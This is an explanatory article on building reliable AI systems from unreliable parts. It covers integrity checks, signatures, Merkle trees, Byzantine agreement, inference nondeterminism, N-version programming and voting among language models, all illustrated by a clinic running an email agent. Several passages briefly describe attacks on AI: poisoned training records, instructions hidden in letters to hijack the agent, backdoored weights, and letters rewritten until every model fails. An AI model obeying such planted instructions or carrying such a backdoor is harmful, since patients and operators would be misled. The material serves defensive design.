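# Building reliable AI systems from unreliable parts: integrity checks, signatures, recovery and audit logs

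## Faults, attackers and the basic tools

Dependable computing is the engineering of systems that keep working correctly when some of their parts break, wear out or misbehave. Many of its methods are ordinary, such as spare copies, check digits, restarts and logbooks. Computer security developed alongside it and dealt with deliberate attacks. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes how the two fields converged as dependability researchers realized that accidents were only part of their problem, and security researchers, who had mostly cared about secrecy, took on keeping data unaltered and services running. An AI system needs protection from both accidents and attacks, because its operator gets most of its data, programs, hardware and learned weights from others.

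### A clinic and its model

Suppose a small clinic wants help with its correspondence. It downloads an open-weight model, a language model whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does. The clinic fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) on its own patient records. It then quantizes the model, storing the weights in fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Eight billion weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The clinic deploys the model as an agent, a model that takes actions through tools. The agent reads incoming mail, looks up patients in a database and sends replies.

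| What the clinic relies on | What can go wrong by accident | What a person can do on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The downloaded weights | A disk garbles part of the file | Someone uploads a doctored copy under the developer's name |
| Software libraries | An update changes a default setting | Someone slips malicious code into a library |
| Patient records | A clerk enters a dose in the wrong unit | An insider plants records that teach the model a harmful habit |
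| The quantization program | Rounding spoils rare but important answers | Its author makes it alter the weights while shrinking them |
| The chips that train and run the model | A worn chip returns a wrong product and no error message | A hosting company runs a cheaper model than the clinic pays for |
| Mail and database | A lookup returns another patient of the same name | A sender hides an instruction to the agent in a letter |
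| Staff and their keys | Someone deletes the only backup | A thief uses a stolen key to approve a doctored model |
| Logs | The disk fills up and logging stops | An intruder deletes the entries about the break-in |

Two of the attacks have common names in the AI literature. In poisoning, an attacker places harmful examples in the data a model learns from. In prompt injection, an agent treats text in the data it reads as an instruction.

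### Kinds of fault

A fault is any departure of a part from its specification, whether accidental or deliberate. Avižienis and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for the cause alone. They call the resulting wrong internal state an error, and the wrong service that reaches the user a failure. In the clinic, a defective memory cell would be the fault, a wrong weight the error, and a wrong dose in a letter the failure. Many errors never cause a failure, because the system overwrites the bad value or never uses it, so a machine can be defective for a long time before anybody notices.

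The mildest fault is a crash fault, in which a part stops working. If the clinic's server crashes, someone notices that it no longer answers, and a second server takes over. In a silent fault, the part keeps running but returns a wrong result without any signal, as some processors do. (Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" to mean nearly the opposite, a part that delivers nothing at all.) The worst is a Byzantine fault, in which a part may behave arbitrarily, including sending different things to different recipients. A file host with such a fault could send the developer's weights to an auditor and altered weights to the clinic, and neither would find anything odd by looking only at its own copy.

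The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes the difficulty through a story about an army. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, and one of the three may be a traitor. If Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat, Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, because he sees the same messages in both cases. He has to obey the commander in case the commander is loyal, and by the same reasoning so does Lieutenant 2, so a treacherous commander can make one attack and the other retreat. In general, when messages are "oral", meaning that the sender controls their content completely, no method copes with m traitors unless there are at least 3m + 1 generals. With written messages that nobody can forge, the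 problem is solvable for any number of traitors, because Lieutenant 2 cannot invent an order from the commander, and a commander who writes two different orders leaves evidence of it.

Any of these faults can happen by chance or be caused deliberately, and the difference matters because most defenses against chance faults rely on probabilities. Suppose the clinic stores the total of each day's doses next to the list. A disk error that turns a 20 into a 52 changes the total, so the check catches it. But a person who adds 10 to one patient's dose and subtracts 10 from another's leaves the total unchanged.

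Stronger error-detecting codes also fail against deliberate changes. CRC-32, a 32-bit checksum common in networks and archive files, misses only about one in four billion random corruptions, but anyone can compute four extra bytes that restore an altered file's original checksum. Spare copies are also less effective against attackers than against random faults. John von Neumann showed in 1956 that a reliable machine can be built from unreliable components, but his result assumes that the components fail independently. An attacker who has found a way into one server has usually found a way into every identical one.

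### Hashes, keys and signatures

Cryptographic tools replace "unlikely to happen by chance" with "infeasible for anyone to bring about". There are four basic ones.

A hash is a short fixed-length fingerprint of data. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns any file into 256 bits, always the same 256 bits for the same file. Since there are more possible files than fingerprints, some files must share a fingerprint. Collision resistance is the guarantee that nobody can find two such files; for SHA-256, the best general method needs about 2¹²⁸ attempts. So if the clinic's copy of the weights has the hash that the developer published, the clinic has the developer's bytes. This works only if the clinic got the published hash by a route the attacker does not control, since an attacker who can replace the file on a web page can usually replace the hash printed beside it.

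A message authentication code closes that gap for two parties who share a secret key. The sender computes a tag from the key and the message, and the receiver recomputes the tag and compares the two. Someone without the key cannot make a valid tag for a new message, even after seeing tags for many messages of their own choosing. The clinic's database server could use these tags to authenticate the agent's queries. Since either holder of the key could have made a given tag, it can't prove to an outsider which of them did. An old message also keeps its valid tag, so an attacker who copies it can send it again unless messages include a number or a time.

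A digital signature removes the need for a shared secret. It consists of three procedures:

1. Key generation produces a private key, which the signer keeps, and a public key, which anyone may have.
2. Signing takes the private key and a message and produces a signature.
3. Verification takes the public key, the message and the signature, and accepts or rejects.

Digital signatures guarantee unforgeability, which means that an attacker who knows the public key and can get the signer to sign messages of the attacker's choice still cannot produce a valid signature on any other message. In practice, a signer signs the hash of a file rather than the file, so the signature is no stronger than the hash. If someone could prepare a harmless model and a harmful one with the same hash, a signature on the first would be valid for the second. Signatures also depend on the signer keeping the private key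 secret and the verifier having the right public key.

The fourth tool, the Merkle tree, represents a whole list with a single hash. Suppose the clinic has four files of records, A, B, C and D, and H is the hash function.

- It first computes H(A), H(B), H(C) and H(D).
- It joins the first two end to end and hashes them, which gives the value AB, and does the same with the last two to get CD.
- The hash of AB and CD together is the root.

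Changing a single character in any file changes the root. To convince an auditor who holds only the root that C was on the list, the clinic hands over C, H(D) and AB. The auditor hashes C, combines it with H(D) to get CD, combines AB with CD, and compares the result with the root. Passing off an altered C would require a collision. Here the proof takes two hashes, and for a million files it takes twenty. (Real designs hash files and inner nodes in slightly different ways, so that nobody can present an inner node as a file.)

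### Why running it again may not settle the matter

These tools compare bytes, so an easy way to check a computation is to repeat it and compare the hashes of the two outputs. This works for much ordinary software, but it often fails for models, even when no attacker has interfered.

Computers store most fractions inexactly and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the answer. Walking Randomly's *Floating point addition is not associative* (2014) shows that in Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.60000000000000009, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.59999999999999998. Evans (2023), in *Why does 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.30000000000000004?*, works through the first addition. The stored values of 0.1 and 0.2 are both slightly too large, and their exact sum falls halfway between two numbers that the machine can store. Under the rule for ties, this sum rounds up. Adding 0.3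 leads to another tie, which also rounds up. In the other order, the stored 0.2 is too large by exactly as much as the stored 0.3 is too small, so they add up to exactly 0.5, and adding 0.1 then rounds down.

A language model adds up thousands of products to get each intermediate number, and a graphics chip (GPU) splits such sums into pieces to work on them at the same time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that results differ between runs mainly because of changes in batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. The software splits the sums differently for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The order in which the pieces finish is mostly not the cause, since a GPU that repeats one matrix multiplication on the same data a thousand times gives identical bits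 each time.

The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change the output when the model has to choose between two nearly equal words. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two runs on the same question that diverge at such a point. One run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The models always chose the most likely word, so there was no deliberate randomness, but after one word differs, the rest of the answer diverges. Across twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, the accuracy of one 7-billion-weight reasoning model had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points on a mathematics contest with only 30 problems, and about 1 point on a set of 500. Using 32-bit arithmetic instead of the usual 16-bit format nearly eliminated the variation.

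Image models behave much the same way. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested six of them in *Reproducible by Seed?* and found that an exact rerun reproduced every image bit for bit, but generating the same image as part of a batch nearly always changed it. For one model, batching made no difference in two of its three number formats.

This is therefore an engineering problem, and it has a partial solution. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, fixed the order of additions in a model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic. Three generations of Nvidia chips then produced identical bits on all seven test multiplications. With the standard library, all three matched on none of the seven, even at 32-bit precision. The work does not fix the order in the model's remaining operations. They also found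 that one model's template inserts the current date into every prompt, so tests that ran past midnight produced disagreements that looked like a hardware effect.

### What a check can show

The security writer Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer argue in *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (Schneier on Security, August 2025) that integrity matters more when AI systems act for people than when they only answer them, because an agent may turn bad data into a payment or a command before anyone has looked at it. They count the undo button, the reboot and the checksum as integrity features. They call for integrity in what enters a system, how the system processes and stores it, and whether the information flows where people would expect. An earlier essay on the same site, *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* (2025), argues that people must be able to correct an AI system when it is wrong.

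The argument for attention to the subject is sound, but the word is doing a lot of work. Schneier and Ottenheimer list biased pictures from an image generator as an integrity failure, next to a corrupted aviation database. A hash or a backup helps with the database. Neither helps with the pictures, since nobody had tampered with anything. In the narrower sense that engineers can test, integrity is the property that data or software has not changed except in authorized ways, and it answers only some of the questions the clinic might ask:

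- Are these the same bytes? A hash settles this for the download. After fine-tuning the hash no longer matches, because the clinic meant to change the weights.
- Who vouches for them? A valid signature points to the holder of a particular key.
- What went into them? This takes provenance, a record of what an object was made from, by whom and by what process, and the record is as honest as whoever wrote it.
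- Did the machine do the computation as claimed? The clinic can repeat it, within the limits above, or ask for an attestation, a signed statement about what somebody built, loaded or ran.
- Who gave this order? A tag or signature ties a request to a key. A letter from a stranger has neither.
- What happened? An audit log helps if nobody could edit it afterwards.
- Can the clinic go back? Only if it kept a known-good state, a stored state of the system that somebody has checked.

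All of these checks can pass while the agent tells a patient to double a dose. The model may have learned that mistake from several old records, or its weights may already have contained a backdoor, hidden behavior that a particular trigger brings out, when the developer signed them. The reason lies in how a fault is defined. A memory chip's specification is to return what was stored, and a check can compare the chip's behavior with that. Avižienis and colleagues allow for the case where a system meets its specification but still fails its users because the specification did not describe what they needed. This is the normal case for a language model, because nobody has written a complete description of a good reply to a patient's letter.

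People judge a model's behavior by testing it, and the tools support that testing. A hash in a signed test report ties the results to one exact file. If the clinic tested the 16-bit model but serves the 4-bit one, the hashes differ, and the report doesn't cover the model that patients use.

### The trusted computing base

Every check depends on something it does not check. The trusted computing base is the set of parts whose failure would defeat the protection, even if everything else worked. "Trusted" here means only that the protection depends on these parts; Avižienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence". When the clinic verifies the signature on its download, the set includes the verifying program, the operating system and processor it runs on, the clinic's copy of the public key, and the developer's protection of the private key. The download site, the network and the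 cable are outside the set, because the verification will catch a file altered by any of them.

Good design moves parts out of the trusted computing base. Suppose the clinic relies only on the agent to protect its records by recognizing and ignoring instructions hidden in letters. The model is then part of the trusted computing base, and nobody can review its eight billion numbers. If the database server instead limits each session to the patient whose letter is open, a fooled model cannot fetch anyone else's records. For that protection, the clinic has to trust a short access rule and the server that enforces it.

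## Redundancy and voting

Redundancy means using more parts than a job needs, so that the job still gets done when some of them fail. If two copies of a program give different outputs, something is wrong, but there is no way to tell from the outputs alone which copy to believe. With three copies, a voter can pass on the answer that at least two of them give, so a single wrong copy has no effect. Engineers call this triple modular redundancy. It can still fail if the voter fails or if two copies fail together.

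### Von Neumann's construction

John von Neumann's 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (published in 1956), analyzed machines whose voters are as unreliable as their other components. His basic component, the majority organ, has three input lines and outputs the value that at least two of them carry. Suppose all three inputs should carry the same signal, but each is independently wrong with probability h. Suppose also that the organ itself errs with probability e, and then outputs the opposite of the majority value.

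1. Exactly two inputs are wrong with probability 3h²(1 − h), and all three with probability h³. So the majority is wrong with probability 3h² − 2h³.
2. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the organ works, or if the majority is right and the organ errs.
3. Adding the two cases gives an output error of e + (1 − 2e)(3h² − 2h³).

With e at 1% and h at 10%, the output error is 3.7%. Feeding three separate copies of this whole arrangement into another majority organ lowers the error to 1.4%. Repeating the step lowers it to 1.06%, and it then settles near 1.03%, a fixed point that another round of voting leaves unchanged. Setting the output error equal to h gives the fixed points h = ½ and h = ½(1 ± √((1 − 6e)/(1 − 2e))). Repeated voting converges to the smallest, roughly e + 3e², from any starting error below one half, so it can't make the output more reliable than the last voter.

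The expression under the root is zero at e = 1/6, and for larger e the only fixed point is h = ½. With e at 20%, an input error of 10% becomes 22%, then 27%, then 31%, and continues toward 50%, where the output carries no information about the input.

Most components in a working circuit combine different signals, and an error on any one input can make the output wrong. If a component fails with probability e and each of its three inputs is wrong with probability at most h, the output error can reach e + 3h. Von Neumann's rigorous construction limits this growth by triplicating everything before a given component, voting on each input line, and feeding only the voted lines into that component. The error bound after each such stage is e + 3[e + (1 − 2e)(3h² − 2h³)], which must not exceed h if the error is to stay under control in a circuit of any depth. This is possible only when e is below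 about 0.0073. To hold the final error to 2%, components must fail no more than 0.41% of the time. Von Neumann notes that extra voting at each stage would relax the 0.0073 limit, but not the limit of 1/6. He also calls the construction impractical because each additional layer roughly triples the number of components, so a chain of 20 components would need about 3.5 billion.

Von Neumann's better method is multiplexing, which carries every signal on a bundle of N lines instead of one. With a tolerance of, say, 10%, the bundle means "on" if at least 90% of its lines are on and "off" if at most 10% are, and anything in between counts as a malfunction. Components process the lines in parallel, and the errors of two input bundles may add up, so a restoring stage follows each operation. It shuffles the lines, groups them in threes and takes the majority of each group. If a fraction a of the lines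 was wrong, about 3a² − 2a³ of them are wrong afterwards, so 21% becomes about 11.4%. With good enough components and enough lines, the chance that a whole bundle malfunctions can be made as small as the designer likes.

The shuffling is needed because each majority organ's output splits into three lines that are always right or wrong together. If all three went into the same organ, its vote could not correct an error. The entire gain comes from the h² term, which comes from multiplying probabilities, and that is valid only when failures are independent. If three copies always fail together, the majority is wrong with probability h, the same as a single copy, and the voter only adds errors of its own.

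Even a small amount of dependence between copies can cause most of the failures in a majority vote. If three copies each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, two or more fail together about 3 times in a million. If a tenth of each copy's failures affect all three at once, the majority fails about 100 times in a million.

Running the same weights on three servers protects the clinic against a dead server or a miscalculating chip, but not against a wrong dose that the model learned in training, because all three copies have the same error.

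### Agreement when some parts lie

A simple vote assumes that each part tells everyone the same thing, but a part with a Byzantine fault may tell different parts different things. Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed that, with oral messages, tolerating f faulty parties requires at least 3f + 1 parties in total. Their proof builds on the case of three generals and one traitor, which has no solution. Suppose a method worked for six parties, two of them faulty. Three generals could then use it by each playing two of the parties. A single traitor would control only two parties, so the loyal generals would reach agreement, which contradicts the three-general result. The same reasoning rules out any method for 3f parties with f of them faulty.

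Four parties are enough to tolerate one fault. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each then follows the majority of the three reports he holds. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal one still has the true order from both the commander and the other loyal lieutenant. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and hold the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. To tolerate f faults, where f is more than one, the lieutenants must also relay the messages relayed to them, over f + 1 rounds in total, and the number of messages grows steeply with f.

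With signed messages, each lieutenant adds his signature to every new order he receives and forwards it to the others. An order that first reaches someone in round f + 1 carries f + 1 signatures. Because at most f parties are traitors, at least one signature belongs to a loyal party, who has already sent the order to everyone. All loyal lieutenants therefore end up with the same set of orders. If the set contains two different orders, the commander is a traitor, and the loyal lieutenants follow an order fixed in advance, such as "retreat".

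The method with signatures requires every participant to notice when a message is missing, but on the internet a silent server may be dead or merely slow. Since f servers may never answer, a group of n has to act after hearing from n − f of them. The silent servers may be honest but slow, while f of those that answered are faulty. The n − 2f honest answers have to outnumber the f faulty ones, so n must again be at least 3f + 1, with or without signatures. This bound applies to faults present at the same time, so some systems periodically restart their replicas from a clean copy.

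Language models are hard to use in these schemes, which require honest replicas to produce identical outputs. Rounding differences can make two honest servers write different text, and a voter that compares text would count one of them as faulty. Operators have to make every server do the arithmetic in the same order, or have the servers vote on something coarser than the text, such as which patient record to open.

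The guarantee also covers only two conditions, that loyal parties act alike and that they follow a loyal commander. Four servers can meet both and still agree on a letter with the wrong dose.

### Independent programmers, shared mistakes

Copies of one program share its mistakes, so N-version programming has N teams write the program separately from the same specification. All N programs run on the same input, and a voter takes the majority output. The method relies on the assumption that programs written independently will fail independently.

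Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from a specification already debugged in an earlier experiment and were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Then all 27 ran on a million further inputs, and a separate, heavily tested program supplied the correct answers.

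Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on slightly under 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, at least two would have failed together on only about 126 inputs. The difference is 100.51 standard deviations, and 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

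The shared mistakes were natural ones. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but fails in borderline cases when the computer rounds. Others, checking whether three points lie on a line, covered only one of the two possible angles, 0 and 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that different people go wrong in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others. They also suggest that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

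Proponents of N-version programming attacked the study for years. The most prominent was Algirdas Avižienis, whose taxonomy of faults supplied the definitions in the previous section. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, quote the objections and answer them:

- The critics' own experiment at UCLA had turned up almost no identical faults, only one pair among the 82 removed before acceptance. The reply is that a voter compares outputs, not faults. Two quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and the UCLA papers did not report how often that happened.
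- The critics called the work a classroom exercise with casual methods and too little testing. The average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, far less often than in the earlier UCLA experiments that reported failure rates.
- They considered the task too small for real diversity, with 6 pages of specification against 64 in the UCLA study. Knight and Leveson answer that the longer document prescribed algorithms and data structures, which makes programs more alike.
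- They objected to counting a vote as failed when the majority was wrong in different ways. A new count, which voted on each of the 241 output values separately, gave identical results.

The reply comes from one side of a heated dispute, but its best evidence is a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities. One of the critics took part in that study, which also found that the failures were not independent. The remaining fair objection is that all these programs were small and written by students.

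With voting, groups of three programs failed on about 0.004% of inputs, some 17 times less often than the average single program. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the groups would have failed on about one input in a million, roughly forty times less often. Knight and Leveson concluded that nobody should calculate a system's reliability by multiplying failure rates, but they did not conclude that N-version programming is useless.

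Some systems use a second program only to detect faults. On the Airbus A310, two programs computed the positions of the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they differed by too much. In a Swedish railway system, the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. This works where stopping is safe. The clinic could do something similar by sending a letter to a staff member whenever two models disagree about a dose, though this would not catch mistakes that both models make.

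### A million steps without an error

Long tasks are a natural place to apply voting to language models, because small error rates compound. A model that gets 99% of steps right will on average make its first mistake after about 100 steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that completed more than a million steps without a mistake. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

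MAKER combines three techniques. It first splits the task into the smallest possible steps, so each call to the model covers one move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy for choosing moves, the previous move and the current position, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. No call includes the long history of moves, so the length of that history cannot cause errors.

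The next technique is voting. For each move, the system keeps asking the model until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. To see how well this works, suppose that each vote is right with probability p, and that every wrong vote goes to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. It contains some number w of wrong votes and w + k right ones, so its probability is pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Swapping right and wrong gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, with probability (1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏpʷ. The first is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever w is. Since every winning sequence has such a mirror image, the right answer wins with probability

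1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.99 and 1,048,575 moves, the results are as follows.

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a move is wrong | Expected wrong moves | Chance of no wrong move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | about 10,500 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | about 107 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | about 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | about 0.01 | 99% |

Raising the required lead from k = 3 to k = 4 adds about one vote per move, and the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. This slow growth depends on splitting the task into very small steps, because two long answers rarely match in every detail. If each move is correct with probability p = 0.99, letting each call handle 1,000 moves would raise the expected cost about 23,000-fold.

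Finally, MAKER discards suspicious answers instead of repairing them, rejecting any that run past 750 tokens (word fragments) or depart from the required format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but they clustered on particular moves. When the system repaired badly formatted answers and allowed long ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than would be expected if errors were independent.

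For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, with k = 3. Every move was correct. One move took 18 votes, far more than any other. In two incorrect sample answers for that move, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and chose the same wrong disk. The right answer eventually won, but this shows that a shared misreading can nearly win a vote.

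The formula assumes, as Meyerson and colleagues state, that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one on any step. Suppose this fails on just 1 step in 10,000, where the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. A million-step task has about 105 such steps. On each of them, the right answer wins 23% of the time with k = 3 and only 1.7% of the time with k = 10. More votes make the wrong answer more likely to win because voting selects the model's most likely answer, which is wrong on these steps.

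This is almost undetectable from average accuracy, which the bad steps lower only from 99% to 98.994%. A trial on 10,000 random steps has more than a one-in-three chance of containing none of them.

The Hanoi run is strong evidence that voting removes scattered errors from a uniform task when someone has supplied the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program also solves the puzzle; they chose it to study how models carry out many steps. Voting on the clinic's letters is harder because no two replies would match word for word. A program or another model would have to decide which replies mean the same thing, and it would become part of the trusted computing base.

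### Do different models make different mistakes?

If one model repeats its mistakes, the clinic could ask several models from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how independent different models' errors are. They used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one with 71 models and one with 349. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both picked the same wrong option.

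In the smaller collection, where each question has three wrong options, the models agreed 60% of the time, while random picks among them would agree a third of the time. In the larger collection, where most questions have ten options, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and used different architectures. So replacing an old model in a voting group with a better one may improve the group's accuracy but make its members' errors less independent.

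Part of this agreement arises because some wrong options are more plausible than others, so models would be expected to agree more often than random picks would. Whatever the cause, the vote fails whenever enough models choose the same wrong option. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade other models. This overrated models weaker than the grader, because their wrong answers were marked correct whenever they matched the grader's own. The same problem can arise whenever one model reviews another's work, including code.

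Forecasting gives weaker evidence. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, to put probabilities on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The errors of each pair of models correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, and Spiro concludes that the three act almost as a single source. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so the shared outcome can itself make two models' errors correlate. If two forecasters picked unrelated numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, on questions that came out "yes" half the time, their errors would correlate at about 0.86. The more useful finding is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, a shared bias that averaging their forecasts cannot remove.

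Adding weak models to a vote can also make it less accurate, because an equal vote lets them overrule stronger ones. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law, without internet access. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly and the worst 57.7%. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time, two others are each right 60% of the time, and all three fail independently. At least two of them are right only 79% of the time, so the clinic would do better to trust the best model alone. Weighting votes by accuracy helps if somebody has measured it on questions like the clinic's. Multiple-choice scores are a poor guide to written work. When the same models answered in free text, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness.

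### What real diversity takes

A vote can catch a mistake only if its members differ in whatever caused the mistake. Using models from different companies is not enough, since companies train their models on much of the same text with similar methods. Three models that read the same wrong entry in a clinic's database will agree on the wrong dose, however different the models are. A member that gets its information elsewhere, such as a pharmacist who telephones the patient, may avoid the error.

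Adding a different kind of checker to a voting group can help more than adding another model. A short program that only compares the dose in a letter with the prescribed range is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a language model. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for ways all copies could fail at once and change the design to prevent those failures, rather than relying on chance for diversity.

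The direct way to measure diversity is to run the candidates on the same cases with known answers and count how often they fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, did this for 38 models on ten benchmarks, with five answers per question from each model. For each pair of models, they took all pairings of answers in which at least one was wrong, and computed the share in which both gave the same wrong answer. To allow for tempting wrong options, they estimated from the other 36 models how often two wrong answers to each question coincide. Their score is

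(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

so that zero means no more shared error than expected and one means the maximum possible.

Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to predict shared errors without an answer key. They collected the models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them with an ordinary compression program, first separately and then in pairs. If two replies contain the same patterns, the pair compresses to little more than the size of one compressed reply. They then repeated the comparison with the characters shuffled, to correct for how often each character appears. Pairs of models whose writing differed most by this measure had an average shared-error score of 0.086, compared with 0.167 for the most similar pairs. Differences in meaning, measured with a standard language-processing model, predicted almost nothing on their own.

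The compression measure could help the clinic draw up a shortlist, but it can't replace a test. Its rank correlation with shared errors was only −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and meaning, and even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected.

Testing can miss the shared mistakes that matter, because they may be rare. If the clinic tries its voting group on n letters and sees no joint failure, the true joint failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show that the group fails on fewer than 1 letter in 10,000, the clinic would need to test it on about 30,000 letters with known correct replies and see no joint failures.

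Such a test covers only letters that resemble the sample. An attacker can keep rewriting a letter until every model in the group gets it wrong. The clinic's three models would all receive the same hidden instruction, and a unanimous vote to follow it would not make it legitimate.

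## Checksums and silent hardware errors

Voting multiplies the amount of computation by the number of copies. For data in storage or in transit, a checksum can reveal a fault using a few extra bits. Whoever writes the data computes the checksum, and whoever reads the data recomputes the checksum and compares the two.

### Parity, CRCs and error-correcting memory

The simplest checksum is a parity bit, an extra bit chosen to make the number of ones in a block even. The block 1011 has three ones, so its parity bit is 1. If one bit flips in transit, the count becomes odd and the receiver rejects the block. Parity catches any odd number of flips but misses any even number, and it does not show which bits are wrong.

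A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) treats the block as a long binary number and divides it by a fixed one, using arithmetic without carries. Adding or subtracting two bits gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The sender appends the remainder to the block. For example, with the divisor 1011, the sender adds three zeros to the block 1101 and divides 1101000 by 1011. The remainder is 001, which replaces the zeros, so the sender transmits 1101001. The receiver divides all seven bits by 1011 and expects a remainder of zero. A 32-bit CRC catches every burst of errors that spans at most 32 bits. This suits cables and disks, where one disturbance tends to damage neighboring bits.

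Error-correcting memory uses several overlapping parity checks, so the combination of checks that fail identifies the wrong bit. Richard Hamming's 1950 code stores four data bits in seven positions, with check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4.

- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

If the bit in position 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail and check 1 passes. Since 2 + 4 = 6, the memory controller flips bit 6 back. An eighth bit holds the parity of the other seven. One flip makes the overall parity odd. Two flips leave it even but make at least one of the three checks fail, so the controller reports an error it can't repair. Engineers call this scheme single-error correction, double-error detection. Server memory usually uses a larger version, with 8 check bits for every 64 data bits.

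Three bit flips in error-correcting memory make the overall parity odd, just as one flip does, so the controller may treat them as a single flip and "repair" a bit that was correct. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) lists this among the gaps in error-correcting memory, along with communication paths that have no such code and errors that arise during computation.

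None of these codes stops an attacker. In the CRC example, adding the divisor 1011 to the end of 1101001 gives 1100010, which also leaves a remainder of zero. The receiver would accept it and read 1100 instead of 1101. Anyone can do this with a real CRC, because the divisor is part of a public standard and adding any multiple of it keeps the remainder at zero. A signed hash prevents this, because the attacker can't find another file with the same hash or sign a new hash.

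### The end-to-end argument

A file of weights passes through a server's disk, several networks, and the clinic's memory and disk before it reaches the clinic's graphics chip. The file can arrive damaged even if each of these has its own checksum. For example, a network card might verify a packet's CRC, and then a software bug might copy part of the wrong packet into the file. The disk would compute a new checksum over the wrong bytes, so the checksum would match on every later read.

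Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1981), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, used a file transfer like this one to decide where a system's checks belong. They listed threats including mistakes in the copying software, transient errors in a processor or its memory, lost or altered packets, and a crash halfway through. Even if designers made each step more reliable, the transfer program would still need a checksum over the whole file and a plan for retrying. With both in place, a more reliable network doesn't make the result more correct.

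Low-level checks are still worth having because they save time. Suppose the clinic downloads its 16 gigabytes in a million blocks, and each block has a 1 in 100,000 chance of damage. With only a final check, a download would succeed about once in 22,000 attempts. If the network checks each block and resends the bad ones, it resends about ten blocks, and the final check nearly always passes. Saltzer and colleagues write that low-level mechanisms are justified "only as performance enhancements".

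The argument depends on choosing the right end point, which for the clinic's weights is the program that loads them onto the graphics chip. A hash check on the day of the download cannot detect a disk fault that occurs a month later, so the loading program should check the hash every time the server starts.

### When the arithmetic is wrong

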